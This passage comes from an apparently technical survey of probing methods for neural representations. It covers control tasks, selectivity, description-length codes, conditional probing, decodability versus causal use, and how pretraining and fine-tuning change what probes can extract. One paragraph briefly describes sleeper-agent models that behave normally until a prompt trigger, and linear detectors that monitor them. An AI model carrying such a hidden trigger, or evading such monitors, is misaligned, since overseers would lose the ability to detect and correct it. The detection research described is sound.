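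The choice of measure also changes which layer looks better. A linear probe for parts of speech reached 97.2% accuracy on ELMo's first contextual layer and 96.6% on its second, which agreed with earlier findings that the first layer was better. But selectivity was higher on the second layer, at 31.4 against 26.0. Hewitt and Liang explain that the first layer is closer to the input, so a probe can more easily identify the word and use it as a shortcut to the tag. They could not tell from these results which layer represents parts of speech better. The second layer's advantage in selectivity did not extend to dependencies, where the bilinear probe was slightly more selective on the first layer, at 6.7 against 6.2.

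Alain and Bengio had compared probes to thermometers that measure the temperature at many places at once. Hewitt and Liang preferred to compare them to craftspeople, whose results depend on both their materials and their skill. A good thermometer doesn't change the temperature it measures, but a probe's high accuracy owes something to the probe as well as to the representation. The control task gives some idea of how well the same probe can do when the representation offers little help.

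### Code length in place of accuracy

Voita and Titov repeated the part-of-speech experiment, but measured description length as well as accuracy. They started with a probe that had two hidden layers of 1,000 units each and had scored badly on selectivity. They also probed ELMo's layer 0, which gives a word the same vector in every sentence.

| ELMo layer | Accuracy, real task (%) | Accuracy, control (%) | Online code, real task (kbits) | Online code, control (kbits) |
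|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93.7 | 96.3 | 173 | 302 |
| 1 | 97.5 | 91.9 | 96 | 515 |
| 2 | 97.3 | 89.4 | 115 | 717 |

At layer 0, accuracy is higher on the random tags than on real parts of speech, although the random tags need a code nearly twice as long. Accuracy is lower on real parts of speech because layer 0 vectors don't depend on context. The vector for "run" is the same whether "run" is a noun or a verb, which limits how well any probe can tag it. A random tag belongs to the word in every context, so a probe that has memorized the word can determine its tag from the vector alone. But memorizing takes many examples, and the poor predictions made along the way lengthen the online code.

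The variational code gave the same ordering, with 163 kbits for the real task and 267 for the control. Its pruning also left a smaller probe for the real task. At layer 0, the probe's second and third layers shrank from 1,000 neurons each to 33 and 49 for parts of speech, but only to 214 and 137 for random tags. Training thus produced a suitable probe size, which Hewitt and Liang had searched for by hand.

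Voita and Titov then tried ten probe settings, with one or two hidden layers of 50, 100, 250, 500 or 1,000 units. At layer 0, eight of the ten probes were more accurate on the control task than on real parts of speech, and the exceptions were the two with 50 units. In all ten settings, the code was shorter for the real task. The layer with the higher accuracy on parts of speech also changed with the random seed. It was layer 1 with one seed (97.48 against 97.31) and layer 2 with another (97.48 against 97.38), while the code lengths of the two layers stayed well apart.

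Voita and Titov describe accuracy as wrong in eight settings and description length as always correct. That is fair if the aim is to measure how much regularity a probe can find with little effort. But the higher control accuracy was right about what the vectors determine, since layer 0 determines the random tags more completely than parts of speech.

Across the ten settings, the code length for real parts of speech at layer 0 ranged only from 163 to 173 kbits, while the code length for random tags ranged from 275 to 438 kbits. The random tags always had the longer code, but the ratio of their code length to that of the real tags varied, from 1.66 for a probe with a single hidden layer of 1,000 units to 2.67 for one with a single hidden layer of 50. Relative extractability is a ratio of this kind, so researchers who report it should expect it to change with the size of the probe, even when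 the order of the features stays the same.

All ten probes were small multilayer perceptrons, which are nonlinear networks with one or two hidden layers. In the earlier example with $a$, $b$ and $ab$, two features changed places because a linear probe could not form a product, but any of these ten could have learned to approximate one. The experiment therefore shows that the order survives changes of width and depth within one broad family of probes, but it could not have detected a reversal between that family and linear probes. The contrast between grammar and random tags is also unusually stark, and two natural features might be much closer. However, the order also held in the finer comparison between layers 1 and 2, where layer 1 had the shorter code for parts of speech in every setting.

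Parts of speech take fewer bits to encode at ELMo's layer 1 than at layer 2, so layer 1 ranks higher by description length, as it does by accuracy, while layer 2 ranks higher by selectivity. These rankings don't contradict each other, because the measures capture different properties. Random tags also take fewer bits at layer 1, and the reduction is proportionally larger than for parts of speech. The control code is 5.4 times as long as the real one at layer 1 and 6.2 times as long at layer 2. Layer 1 is therefore the better choice for learning parts of speech from few examples, and layer 2 is better when grammar should stand out most from word identity.

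Voita and Titov's other set of experiments replaced the control task with a control model. They kept ELMo's layer 0 but filled all the weights above it with random matrices, so that the upper layers mixed context into each word's vector without having learned how. They compared this model with the trained one on seven tasks, with these results at layer 1:

| Task | Accuracy, trained / random (%) | Online code, trained / random (kbits) |
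|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 97.8 / 95.7 | 192 / 294 |
| Phrase type | 86.4 / 77.6 | 570 / 1,081 |
| Named entities | 95.0 / 93.5 | 27 / 35 |
| Coreference | 92.9 / 90.7 | 51 / 65 |

On part of speech, accuracy differs by only 2.1 points between the trained and random models, while the code for the random model is 53% longer. This contrast is partly a matter of scale, because accuracies of 97.8% and 95.7% mean 2.2 and 4.3 errors per hundred words, so the random model leads to about twice as many errors. The choice of code also mattered in one case, coreference (deciding whether two expressions refer to the same thing) at layer 2. There the variational code was slightly shorter for the random model, at 54.3 kbits against 56.8, whereas the online code was shorter and accuracy was higher for the trained model.

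### How much data the probe gets, and which data

Giving a probe more training data can change the ranking of representations, even if the probe's architecture stays the same. Whitney and colleagues found that the ranking of ELMo's layers changed when they gave the probe more examples. The same happened with images of handwritten digits, for which they compared raw pixels, the last hidden layer of a network trained on photographs, and the vectors from an autoencoder, a network trained to compress each digit into a short vector and reconstruct it. With 60 labelled digits, the autoencoder's vectors had the shortest code, at 94, against 123 for the photograph network and 147 for pixels. With 31,936 digits, the photograph network had by far the shortest code, at 2,165, against 4,898 for the autoencoder and 5,002 for pixels. At that point the probe's loss was higher on the autoencoder's vectors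 than on pixels, but pixels still had the longest code because description length includes the losses from the early stages.

A theoretical example in the same paper shows why such reversals happen. Each input is a string of $d$ random bits, and the label says whether the number of ones at certain secret positions is odd or even. One representation is the label, flipped with some probability $\alpha$ below one half. The other is the raw string. A probe can use the noisy label immediately, but it will always be wrong a fraction $\alpha$ of the time. The raw string is useless at first, but after slightly more than $d$ examples, a probe that solves the resulting equations can find the secret positions and make no further errors. The better representation therefore changes from the noisy label to the raw string as the dataset grows.

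The effect of more data here depends on the type of probe. With two secret positions, the label is the product $ab$ from the earlier example in different notation, and a linear probe can extract no usable information about it from the raw bits. Even with unlimited data, the raw string would never give such a probe more usable information than the noisy label does.

Besides surplus description length, Whitney and colleagues propose a second measure that fixes the required quality of prediction instead of the number of examples. This measure, $\varepsilon$ sample complexity, is the smallest number of examples that brings the probe's expected loss down to the tolerance $\varepsilon$:

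$$\varepsilon\mathrm{SC}(\phi, A) = \min\{\, n : L(A_\phi, n) \le \varepsilon \,\}.$$

Here $L(A_\phi, n)$ is the expected loss of a probe trained by procedure $A$ on $n$ examples of representation $\phi$. To reach a tolerance of 0.1, the probe needed 3,395 digit images with the photograph network's representation, 31,936 with raw pixels, and more than the dataset contained with the autoencoder's vectors. With 60 images, no representation reached the tolerance, so both measures returned only lower bounds. This is an advantage over accuracy and description length, which rank the representations from 60 examples whether or not the ranking is meaningful.

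The ranking can now depend on the chosen tolerance. Suppose the noisy label in the theoretical example is wrong 10% of the time, which makes its lowest possible loss 0.47 bits. With a tolerance of 0.5 bits, the noisy label needs only a few examples, and the raw string needs about $d$. With a tolerance of 0.4 bits, the noisy label cannot reach the tolerance with any number of examples. Whitney and colleagues suggest basing the tolerance on the requirements of an application or, for research, on the loss of a large model trained on the raw data. They also suggest combining several training procedures to reduce the dependence on the probe, but leave this to future work.

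The kind of data matters too, because a probe can learn the wrong feature. *Representation in large language models* (Yetman, 2025) discusses an experiment in which Levinstein and Herrmann trained probes to separate true from false statements using activations from the language model LLaMA. The probes worked well until they were tested on negated versions of the statements. Accuracy then dropped sharply, for some probes to below chance. The probes had probably learned some other feature that accompanied truth in their training data, much as the classifier learned Spanish instead of code. Anyone using such a probe to measure the extractability of truth would be measuring the extractability of that other feature.

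### What a control task controls for

Hewitt and Liang wrote that only the probe can learn a control task, since random tags cannot be part of what ELMo learned about language. In *Probing via Prompting*, Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022) found reason to doubt this. They left GPT-2 unchanged and trained a prefix, 200 artificial token vectors placed before the text, so that the model's next-token prediction would be the part of speech. They compared this with ordinary probes, which put a classifier on top of the model, using both the trained GPT-2 and a copy with random weights.

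| Probe | Trained: part of speech (%) | Trained: control (%) | Random: part of speech (%) | Random: control (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prefix | 94.3 | 74.5 | 13.1 | 7.7 |
| Two-layer perceptron | 94.0 | 69.6 | 47.9 | 45.7 |
| Linear | 89.6 | 48.8 | 38.8 | 35.8 |

The two usual checks lead to opposite conclusions about how much the prefix probe learns by itself. On the random model, it does hardly better than always guessing the most common tag (12.6%), which suggests that it learns very little. But on the trained model, it has the lowest selectivity of the three probes, 19.8 against 40.8 for the linear probe, which would mean that it learns the most. Li and colleagues traced the conflict to the control task. Accuracy on the task's random tags fell substantially for every probe when the model's weights were random, so the task does not test the probe alone.

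*Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) describes a decomposition by Zhu and Rudzicz that helps to explain this. It splits a probe's loss into the loss that even a perfect probe would have and the extra loss of the actual probe. A control label is a function of the word, so if the vectors identify the word, a perfect probe would have no loss and all of the actual probe's loss is extra. Random weights almost never give two different prompts the same vector, so the information about each word is probably still there in the random GPT-2. But it is in a less convenient form, and the extra loss is larger. A control task thus measures how easily this probe can read word identity from this representation, which is itself an extractability and depends on both the probe and the representation.

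Recent work on larger models shows the same dependence. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) reports selectivity at successive stages of training for two open Pythia language models. For two measures of a word's place in the grammatical structure, selectivity rose steadily during training but was negative at every stage, because a linear probe could so easily identify the word. For tasks about short word sequences, none of the test sequences occurred in the probe's training set, so the control probe could not predict their labels. Its $R^2$ fell below zero, which pushed selectivity above the real probe's own score. In both cases, the level of selectivity reflects the design of the control more than the feature.

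*From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026), which probes for the number of characters in a word, uses no control tasks. Its training and test words never overlap, so memorizing words cannot help. Another option is to design a control around a shortcut the probe might exploit. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) used probes to predict which internal states from a model's step-by-step reasoning would succeed when patched into another run of the model. Early states succeed more often, so a probe could score well by recognizing a state's position. One of the paper's controls therefore shuffles the real labels among states at the same position. All 50 main probes beat this control. The average margin in AUROC, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation, was 0.284 for one model and 0.263 for the other.

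Conditional probing handles word identity more directly, by giving it to the probe. Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, train one probe on a baseline, such as the word vectors from layer 0, and a second on the baseline joined to the representation of interest. The difference in their performance measures what the representation adds to the baseline. The usual comparison trains the second probe on the representation alone, which can be misleading. For example, a representation that encoded part of speech only for ambiguous words would do worse than the baseline, because most words are unambiguous, even though it contained exactly the information the word vectors lack.

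Hewitt and colleagues used this method to revisit ELMo's layers, using linear probes and measuring the gain in bits of V-information. In the usual comparison, layer 1 added 0.20 bits about coarse parts of speech and layer 2 added 0.16. When the probe also had the word vectors, the figures were 0.22 and 0.20. Much of layer 2's apparent deficit therefore came from losing word identity rather than grammar, as Hewitt and Liang had suspected, though layer 1 remained slightly ahead. In RoBERTa, a transformer with twelve layers, the part-of-speech information that the word vectors lack persisted much deeper into the network than the usual comparison suggests. Conditioning on the word vectors did not change the trend for named entities or sentiment. The method does not determine which probe family to use, and Hewitt and colleagues note that description length does not either.

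### Building the probe like the model

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2022) argue in *The Architectural Bottleneck Principle* that a probe meant to measure how much information a part of the model could extract should have the same architecture as that part. The choice of probe family therefore depends on which part is being studied. For the final layer of a typical language model, which is a linear map followed by a softmax, the probe should be linear.

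They applied the principle to syntax. Attention heads are the only components of a transformer that combine information from several words, so any use of the relations between words has to go through them. A head gives each pair of words $i$ and $j$ a weight,

$$w_{ij} = \frac{\exp\big((K r_i)^\top Q r_j\big)}{\sum_{j'} \exp\big((K r_i)^\top Q r_{j'}\big)},$$

where $r_i$ is the vector of word $i$ and $K$ and $Q$ are matrices that training sets. The probe has the same form, with new matrices that start out random. To turn its weights into a prediction about grammar, Pimentel and colleagues multiplied the weights of all the links in a proposed dependency tree and divided by the sum of such products over all possible trees. An efficient algorithm computes that sum without listing the trees.

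An English sentence contains an estimated 31.2 bits of information about its syntax tree on average. The probe extracted up to 28.0 bits from BERT, 27.7 from ALBERT and 25.5 from RoBERTa, but far less from an untrained transformer. Forcing $K$ and $Q$ to be equal, which resembles a popular earlier design for syntax probes, reduced the best English result to 23 bits. A researcher using the more restricted probe would have substantially underestimated how much of this information an attention head could use.

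The probe has the same structure as BERT's attention heads but not their weights, and Pimentel and colleagues present their figure only as an upper bound on what BERT extracts. When they put the weights of BERT's own heads into the same formula, no head produced anything much like a syntax tree. The information may be spread over several heads, or BERT may not use it in this form.

### Decodable and usable

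The same gap affects every kind of probe. Yetman compares it to a scavenger hunt, where someone cleverer than me may solve a clue that I can't. Likewise, a large probe may compute something from a representation that the model's later layers cannot. Small probes reduce this worry because the later layers are more likely to be able to compute what a small probe can, just as an adult can surely follow clues that a child can.

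The argument for small probes shows only that a network with the capacity of the later layers could learn to read the feature. But the later layers have fixed weights, and reading the feature may never have helped reduce the pretraining loss. They also receive the representation through their own weight matrices, while a probe can be trained to read any direction.

To test whether a model uses a feature, researchers intervene on the representation. In amnesic probing, as *Understanding AI from the Inside* explains, they take the direction $w$ that a linear probe uses and remove it from the representation $h$:

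$$\tilde{h} = h - \frac{h^\top w}{\lVert w \rVert^2}\, w.$$

They then run the rest of the model on $\tilde{h}$. If its performance drops, the removed information probably mattered, as long as the removal did not damage anything else. If nothing changes, the model may still have used the feature, since another copy may remain elsewhere.

In *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026) ran such tests on small transformers trained to close nested brackets in the right order, which requires finding the most recent bracket still open. Probes could read each position's nesting depth and the distance between brackets in the nesting structure from the model's activations. But removing the directions for depth had almost no effect on accuracy, and neither did removing a few directions for distance. Blocking attention from the closing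 bracket to its partner cut accuracy on distant pairs by about 97 percentage points, compared with 1.4 for blocking attention to a random position. A similar pattern appeared in a model trained to match verbs to their subjects.

These models had only two layers and one attention head per layer, and both tasks depend on finding a single earlier token, which favours this kind of result. Further interventions by Sharma and colleagues suggested that depth and distance do help the model compute where to attend. So the experiment shows that a model can do without an easily decoded direction at the point where the probe finds it, but the feature may still play a part elsewhere.

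Low decodability does not prove that a feature is irrelevant either. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) reports both kinds of mismatch in image models that count objects. In the middle layers, swapping the tokens that cover the objects between images changed the answer, although probes recovered little about the count. In the final layer, probes could read the count from these tokens, but swapping them no longer changed the answer.

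A probe's weights are also a poor guide to which parts of a representation matter. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) uses a sparse autoencoder, which breaks activations into a large number of more specific components, to find the components most closely aligned with the direction of a truth probe. Selecting components by both their alignment and how they activate changed the model's true-or-false answers in 17.6% of cases, nearly three times as often as selecting them by alignment alone.

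A probe can answer more accurately than the model even when later stages have not lost the information. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) gives a simple hypothetical example in which a model computes a score for each of two answers and outputs the answer with the higher score. The first score is always higher, so the model always gives the first answer, but the exact value of the second score reveals which answer is right. A probe on the layer before the scores would be correct every time the model was wrong. A probe on the scores would be too, because the information is still present until the last step, when the model chooses the answer with the higher score.

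The gap does not matter for some purposes, such as monitoring. *Understanding AI from the Inside* describes work by MacDiarmid and colleagues on sleeper agents, models trained to behave normally until a trigger appears in the prompt. A simple linear detector separated triggered from normal behaviour with an AUROC above 0.99, and a monitor needs only that separation, whether or not the model uses the same direction. Predicting the outcome of further training is different, because training can make later layers use features that they did not use before. Under the architectural principle, the probe should then be the whole trainable network, which is how Lovering and colleagues measured their code lengths.

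## Experiments that change what the model was trained on

Experiments that change a model's training while keeping the feature and probe fixed show how much of the feature's extractability comes from what the model has learned. The baseline is an untrained network, from which probes can extract more than one might expect.

In *What shapes feature representations?* (2020), Hermann and Lampinen made two sets of synthetic images. Each Navon image shows a large letter (the shape) built from small copies of another letter (the texture). Each Trifeature image shows an object with one of ten shapes, ten textures and ten colours. They fed the images to two untrained image networks, AlexNet and ResNet-50, and trained linear probes on the upper layers. The probes read colour perfectly from both networks, and read shape better than texture. On the Navon images, where guessing would give 4.3% accuracy,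 they identified each letter with over 60% accuracy from AlexNet's last convolutional layer but only about 25% from ResNet-50.

Hermann and Lampinen then trained networks to classify Trifeature images by one feature while the other two varied independently. After training, probes decoded that feature more accurately, unless accuracy was already perfect, and decoded the other two less accurately, though still above chance.

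A feature can become less extractable during training even if it predicts every label. In another version of the images, shape and colour always went together, so the network could use either. After training, probes read colour from AlexNet almost perfectly but shape much less accurately, and in two layers they read shape less accurately than before training. When shape and texture went together, the network favoured shape. In both cases it favoured the feature that had been easier to read before training, and ResNet-50 favoured the same features. Hermann and Lampinen therefore suggest examining untrained networks, which takes little compute, to predict which features a model might use. Two pairs of features are weak evidence for a general rule, but the idea is close to the one behind relative extractability.

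They also tested whether ease can outweigh reliability, using strings of 32 bits and a small fully connected network. Half of each string carried an easy feature, which a linear function can extract. The other half carried a hard one, the exclusive-or of two bits, which is the product $ab$ again. Before training, a linear probe decoded the easy feature with about 75% accuracy and the hard one no better than chance. The trained network relied more on the easy feature even when it matched the label only 80% of the time and the hard one matched 90% of the time.

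Even when the easy feature matched the label only 65% of the time, the network learned it first. Later in the same training run, as the network learned the hard feature, the easy one became less decodable again.

Networks can keep such biases even after they have learned every feature. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024) describes networks whose representations favoured some features over others, even though the networks were trained to compute all of them. *Representation biases* (2025) adds that pretraining a network on the hard feature narrowed the gap between it and the easy one, although learning order did not explain the whole gap. This kind of bias can lead to a difference in code length, as with the feature stored at a hundredth of the usual scale, but the two are not the same.

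### How much text a feature needs

In *Learning Which Features Matter*, Warstadt, Zhang and colleagues (2020) asked a similar question about the amount of pretraining text. They pretrained twelve versions of RoBERTa, three each on 1 million, 10 million, 100 million and 1 billion words. With the public RoBERTa-base, which was trained on about 30 billion words, they had models at five amounts of text, across which a probe could track a single feature. All of these models are tiny by current standards, with at most 125 million parameters.

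In *When Do You Need Billions of Words of Pretraining Data?*, Zhang, Warstadt and colleagues (2020) ran ten probing tasks on this series and on untrained copies. They used the same kind of small nonlinear probe throughout and measured its accuracy and the online code length. For syntactic tasks, such as part-of-speech tagging, they estimated that about 10 million words give 90% of the possible improvement in accuracy. Semantic tasks, such as identifying who did what to whom, were still improving slightly after 100 million words. The one commonsense task, which requires working out what an ambiguous pronoun refers to, improved substantially only between 1 billion and 30 billion words.

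Code lengths, like probe accuracy, put syntax before semantics. Most of the reduction in code length came within the first 100 million words, and it came sooner for syntax. On the commonsense task, the probes probably failed to learn at all, and code lengths showed no clear trend. The claim that commonsense comes last therefore rests on probe accuracy for a single task.

Like Voita and Titov, Zhang and colleagues also split each code length into the length needed to encode the labels with the final probe and a remainder, the model part, that describes the probe itself. On most tasks the model part was smallest for the untrained encoder, which is a reason not to treat it as a pure measure of effort.

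Suppose Alice has 1,000 binary labels and a representation from which her probe learns nothing. The probe gives every label a probability of one half, so the online code takes 1,000 bits. The final probe also needs 1,000 bits, which leaves a model part of zero. The easy language feature from the first example has an online code of 230 bits. If its final probe needs 50, its model part is 180 bits. By the model part alone, the useless representation looks better. Zero is the correct model part for a probe that learned nothing, but only the total code length shows that the feature was hard to extract.

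Some features were still becoming easier to extract at the end of the series. *SocioProbe* (Lauscher, Bianchi and colleagues, 2022) used the same models to predict the gender and age of a text's author. The average F1 score, a measure of accuracy, rose by only 0.3 points between 100 million and 1 billion words of training text, but by 8.6 points between 1 billion and 30 billion. Part of that jump may come from the kind of training text. RoBERTa-base was also trained on news and web pages, while the smaller models were trained only on Wikipedia and self-published books, and the probes were applied to reviews and social media posts.

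### Representing a feature and preferring it

Warstadt and colleagues originally built the series to find out when a model that represents a linguistic feature also begins to rely on it rather than on a surface feature. They paired four linguistic features with five surface features to make 20 ambiguous classification tasks. In one task, every training sentence with label 1 has a main verb ending in "-ing" and contains the word "the", while sentences with label 0 have neither property. After fine-tuning a model on such data, they tested it on sentences with only one of the two properties, built from different templates. The linguistic bias score is the correlation between the model's answers and the linguistic feature. It is 1 if the model always follows the linguistic feature and −1 if it always follows the surface feature.

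A model's preference for one feature over another means little if it cannot learn both, so each model was first fine-tuned on every feature separately. Most models scored near the maximum on most features, even after little pretraining. The exceptions were two linguistic features that models pretrained on fewer than 100 million words learned poorly. The analysis excluded runs that failed these checks.

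On the fully ambiguous tasks, only RoBERTa-base showed a linguistic bias with any regularity, and it still often followed the surface feature. To compare the other models, Warstadt and colleagues replaced 0.1%, 0.3% or 1% of the training sentences with ones whose labels matched the linguistic feature but not the surface feature.

| Words of pretraining | Share of such sentences at which the linguistic feature overtakes |
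|---|---|
| 1 million | never fully, even at 1% |
| 10 million | between 0.3% and 1% |
| 100 million | between 0.3% and 1% |
| 1 billion | between 0.1% and 0.3% |
| 30 billion | already under way at 0% |

The preference also depended on which features were paired. Without contradicting sentences in the training data, most models followed grammar over sentence length but strongly favoured title case over grammar. When the cue was the word "the", only RoBERTa-base usually followed the grammar without such sentences. On one of the title-case tasks, it needed 10 contradicting sentences in 10,000 to follow the grammar reliably, while the models pretrained on 100 million and 1 billion words needed 100.

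Warstadt and colleagues conclude that models learn to represent linguistic features early and learn to prefer them much later, between 1 billion and 30 billion words of training data. The comparison is imperfect because the 1-million-word models are also smaller and RoBERTa-base was trained on different kinds of text. The separate checks also measured accuracy, not effort, so they cannot rule out that the linguistic features kept becoming easier to extract relative to the surface ones long after accuracy stopped changing.

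Zhang and colleagues expected code length to improve later than accuracy, but the two curves had much the same shape. They measured no surface features, so they could not calculate relative extractability. They also caution that their method may not separate whether information is present from how accessible it is well enough.

### Following a single training run

More recent work mostly uses checkpoints, copies of a model's weights saved during training. In *PolyPythias*, van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) followed Pythia models of up to 410 million parameters, each trained from ten random seeds. They used linear probes and a variational code on seven linguistic tasks, and compared each code length with that of the untrained model. The code lengths began to fall around step 1,000, after about 2 billion tokens, and levelled off around step 10,000 of 143,000. They changed similarly across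 seeds, so the timing is not peculiar to one run.

Two billion tokens is far more than the 10 million words that were enough for most syntax in the RoBERTa series, but the two figures measure different things. The 10 million words are the size of the text collection, and models trained on small collections could read the same text many times, so a feature may need little text but a lot of training.

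Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves*, applied the same linear probe to 37 early checkpoints of OLMo-2 1B, another open language model. Each probe had to distinguish between the two sentences in near-identical pairs. The table shows when average accuracy across layers first reached 70%, and the accuracy of a classifier given only which words occur.

| Feature | Example of a contrast | Step reaching 70% | Words alone (%) |
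|---|---|---|---|
| Moral wording | "betrayed" / "greeted" | 1,000 | 86 |
| Sentiment | "excellent" / "terrible" | 2,000 | 80 |
| Moral meaning in context | lying to "protect" / to "humiliate" | 5,000 | 63 |
| Grammaticality | normal / scrambled word order | 6,000 | 59 |

The order follows how well the words alone predict each feature. Grammar comes last here, although syntax came first in the RoBERTa series. The two results are compatible because Zhang and colleagues probed for the grammatical role of particular words, whereas this probe had to detect an error somewhere in a sentence from one averaged vector. The claim that syntax is learned first is too vague to be true or false unless it specifies the feature and the probe.

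Moral meaning in context became more extractable during training, and not merely because the probe learned a few telling words. Reblitz-Richardson trained the probe on three types of sentence and tested it on a fourth that shared almost none of their contrasting words. The probe's accuracy rose from 55% in the untrained model to about 82% by step 9,000, while a word-only classifier reached about 60%.

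Longer pretraining does not make every feature readable. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* tests whether a probe can tell which of six listed tasks belongs to a named item, so guessing gives 17% accuracy. In Pythia models with at least 1 billion parameters, accuracy at a middle layer rose during pretraining to between 65% and 71%. In the 160- and 410-million-parameter models, accuracy showed no clear rise and ended at or near the guessing rate.

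The content of the training text matters as well as its amount. *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models* (2025) studies factual relations, such as between a country and its capital. At every stage of pretraining, how well a linear map captured a relation correlated strongly with how often its subjects and objects occurred together in the training text. *Crosscoding Through Time* (2025) compares checkpoints by decomposing their activations into shared components instead of training probes. In Pythia-1B, components specific to the earliest checkpoints mostly detected suffixes and irregular plurals, while later ones responded to more abstract grammar and meaning.

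A probe can detect a feature earlier in training than the model's outputs show it. *Learning to Read Out* (He, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tested whether Pythia-6.9B would continue "The keys to the cabinet" with "are" or "is". By step 512, a linear probe on the final hidden state could tell singular from plural subjects almost perfectly, while the model's choice of verb was still at chance. The readout, the matrix that turns this state into word scores, was still being learned.

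He and colleagues then trained small models that differed only in how fast the readout learned. With a slower readout, the early gap between a probe and the model's output was larger, and in the slowest run it closed at step 2,048 instead of by step 1,024. Final losses were almost the same. The RoBERTa result concerns a different delay, because after fine-tuning those models could already express the linguistic feature but relied on the surface feature when both were available.

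### The same features in a different order

*Decodable but Not Actionable* (2026) shows, in eight language models, that pretraining can help linear probes much more with one feature than with another. The features, P1 and P2, are properties of geometric constraints. With random weights, the probes reached an F1 score of roughly 0.5 for P1 and 0.68 to 0.69 for P2. With pretrained weights, they reached 0.68 to 0.72 for P1 and 0.72 to 0.74 for P2, nearly closing the gap. The input already contained the information about P1, because a nonlinear classifier scored about 0.70 on the raw numbers describing the constraints, although a linear one scored only 0.37. Pretraining had put that information into a form that a linear probe could use.

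In Hermann and Lampinen's experiments with letter images, training could even change which feature was easier to extract. Training a network to name the large letter made that letter easier to read than in the untrained network, and the small letter harder. Training on the small letter had the opposite effect. The large letter was therefore the more extractable feature in the first trained network, and the small letter in the second. The images came from the same set and the probes from the same family, so the difference in $\mathrm{MDL}(f;\ \phi,\ A,\ n)$ comes from the representation $\phi$.

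## Measurements before and after fine-tuning

Fine-tuning changes the weights below a probe, so a code length measured beforehand describes only the pretrained representation $\phi_0$, not the representation $\phi_t$ after $t$ steps of fine-tuning. Each update depends on what the upper layers can extract from the current $\phi_t$. If the first hundred steps make a feature easier to extract, the next hundred start from that improved representation.

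Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*, analysed a case simple enough to follow by hand. The network computes $v^\top B x$, where $B$ holds the pretrained features and $v$ is a new output layer. For a squared error on one example,

$$\frac{\partial}{\partial B}\,\tfrac12\big(v^\top B x - y\big)^2 = \big(v^\top B x - y\big)\, v\, x^\top .$$

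An update therefore changes how $B$ treats inputs that resemble $x$. For any direction $u$ at right angles to every training input, $Bu$ does not change. But $v$ adapts to the changed features, so its errors grow on unfamiliar inputs, where it receives a mixture of changed and unchanged features. The errors are worse when $v$ is randomly initialized, because its large early errors produce large changes in $B$. Across ten image datasets, full fine-tuning was on average about 2 points more accurate than a linear probe on familiar data and about 7 points less accurate on unfamiliar data. Training $v$ alone first and then the whole network gave better results on both. The size of the change in the representation thus depends on the starting state of the output layer, which a probe of $\phi_0$ can't measure.

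### What a failing probe can mean

Suppose a probe for "is in Spanish" has 95% accuracy on a pretrained model and 60% on its fine-tuned successor.

The information may be lost to that family of probes, in which case a new probe of the same kind, trained on the fine-tuned model, will fail too. The vectors almost certainly still determine the prompt, so the information is unlikely to be lost altogether.

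Fine-tuning may instead have changed how the activations encode the information. A linear probe gives an activation $h$ the score $w^\top h + b$. If fine-tuning rotates every activation by a matrix $R$, a probe with weights $Rw$ does exactly as well as the old one did, while the old weights may do badly. If fine-tuning adds the same vector $c$ to every activation, every score changes by $w^\top c$, so the order of the scores stays the same and only the threshold is wrong. Accuracy could then fall to chance, while AUROC, which depends only on the order, would not change.

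The model may also have stopped using the feature. That alone does not lower a probe's accuracy, so detecting it requires testing the model's outputs on inputs, such as Spanish prose, that separate the feature from others.

| Change in the model | Old probe | Newly trained probe | Outputs on separating inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information lost to the probe family | fails | fails | usually stop following the feature |
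| Information rotated or shifted | may fail | works | may still follow the feature |
| Information present but unused | works, unless the information also moved | works | do not follow the feature |

If a new probe trained after fine-tuning is as accurate as the one trained before, this shows only that the information is still available. Determining whether the feature is as extractable as before requires measuring the code length again.

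The old probe can also fail when the weights have not changed. Aleksandrov, Bashirov and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Drift Is a Mechanism*, added uninformative padding to the prompts of a frozen Gemma 2 model. The activations shifted and probes transferred less well. A fair comparison of two models therefore needs identical prompts, with a chat template around both sets or neither.

### Debiasing that made the cues easier to read

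*Debiasing Methods in Natural Language Understanding Make Bias More Accessible* (Mendelson and Belinkov, 2021) provides the clearest case of outputs and extractability diverging. It studies natural language inference, where a model decides whether a premise entails a hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither. The standard datasets, SNLI and MNLI, contain two well-known spurious features. The first is word overlap: the label tends to be "entailment" when all the hypothesis's words also occur in the premise. Models that rely on overlap will predict that "the judge thanked the lawyer" entails "the lawyer thanked the judge". The second is negation: the label tends to be "contradiction" when the hypothesis contains a word like "not" or "nobody". Negation is a similar cue in FEVER, a dataset for checking claims against evidence.

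Debiasing methods try to stop a model from relying on such cues. Each of those tested begins with a weak model that captures the cue, either because it receives only the cue as input or because it is too small or has too little data to learn much else. The main model, here BERT, then trains with less credit for examples that the weak model already gets right. In debiased focal loss, an example's loss is

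$$-(1-p_b)^{\gamma}\,\log p_m ,$$

where $p_b$ and $p_m$ are the probabilities that the weak and main models give to the correct label. With $\gamma = 2$, an example at $p_b = 0.9$ has a weight of 0.01 and one at $p_b = 0.1$ has a weight of 0.81. A second method, product of experts, multiplies the two models' predictions during training and uses the main model alone afterwards. Confidence regularization trains a new model to imitate a teacher whose predictions have been softened wherever the weak model is confident.

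Mendelson and Belinkov trained every model with five random seeds and fitted linear probes to the vector that BERT computes for the whole sentence pair. The probes had to detect the cue: whether all the words overlap, whether the hypothesis is a subsequence of the premise, or whether it contains a negation. They measured extractability by compression, the uniform code length divided by the online code length, so a higher value means a more extractable cue. To evaluate the models' outputs, they used test sets on which the cue doesn't help. For overlap, these were the pairs in the HANS dataset that overlap without entailment. The table gives some of the MNLI results.

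| Model | Compression, overlap | HANS accuracy, overlap (%) | Compression, subsequence | HANS accuracy, subsequence (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT with random weights | 1.4 | – | 1.4 | – |
| Pretrained BERT | 1.9 | – | 1.9 | – |
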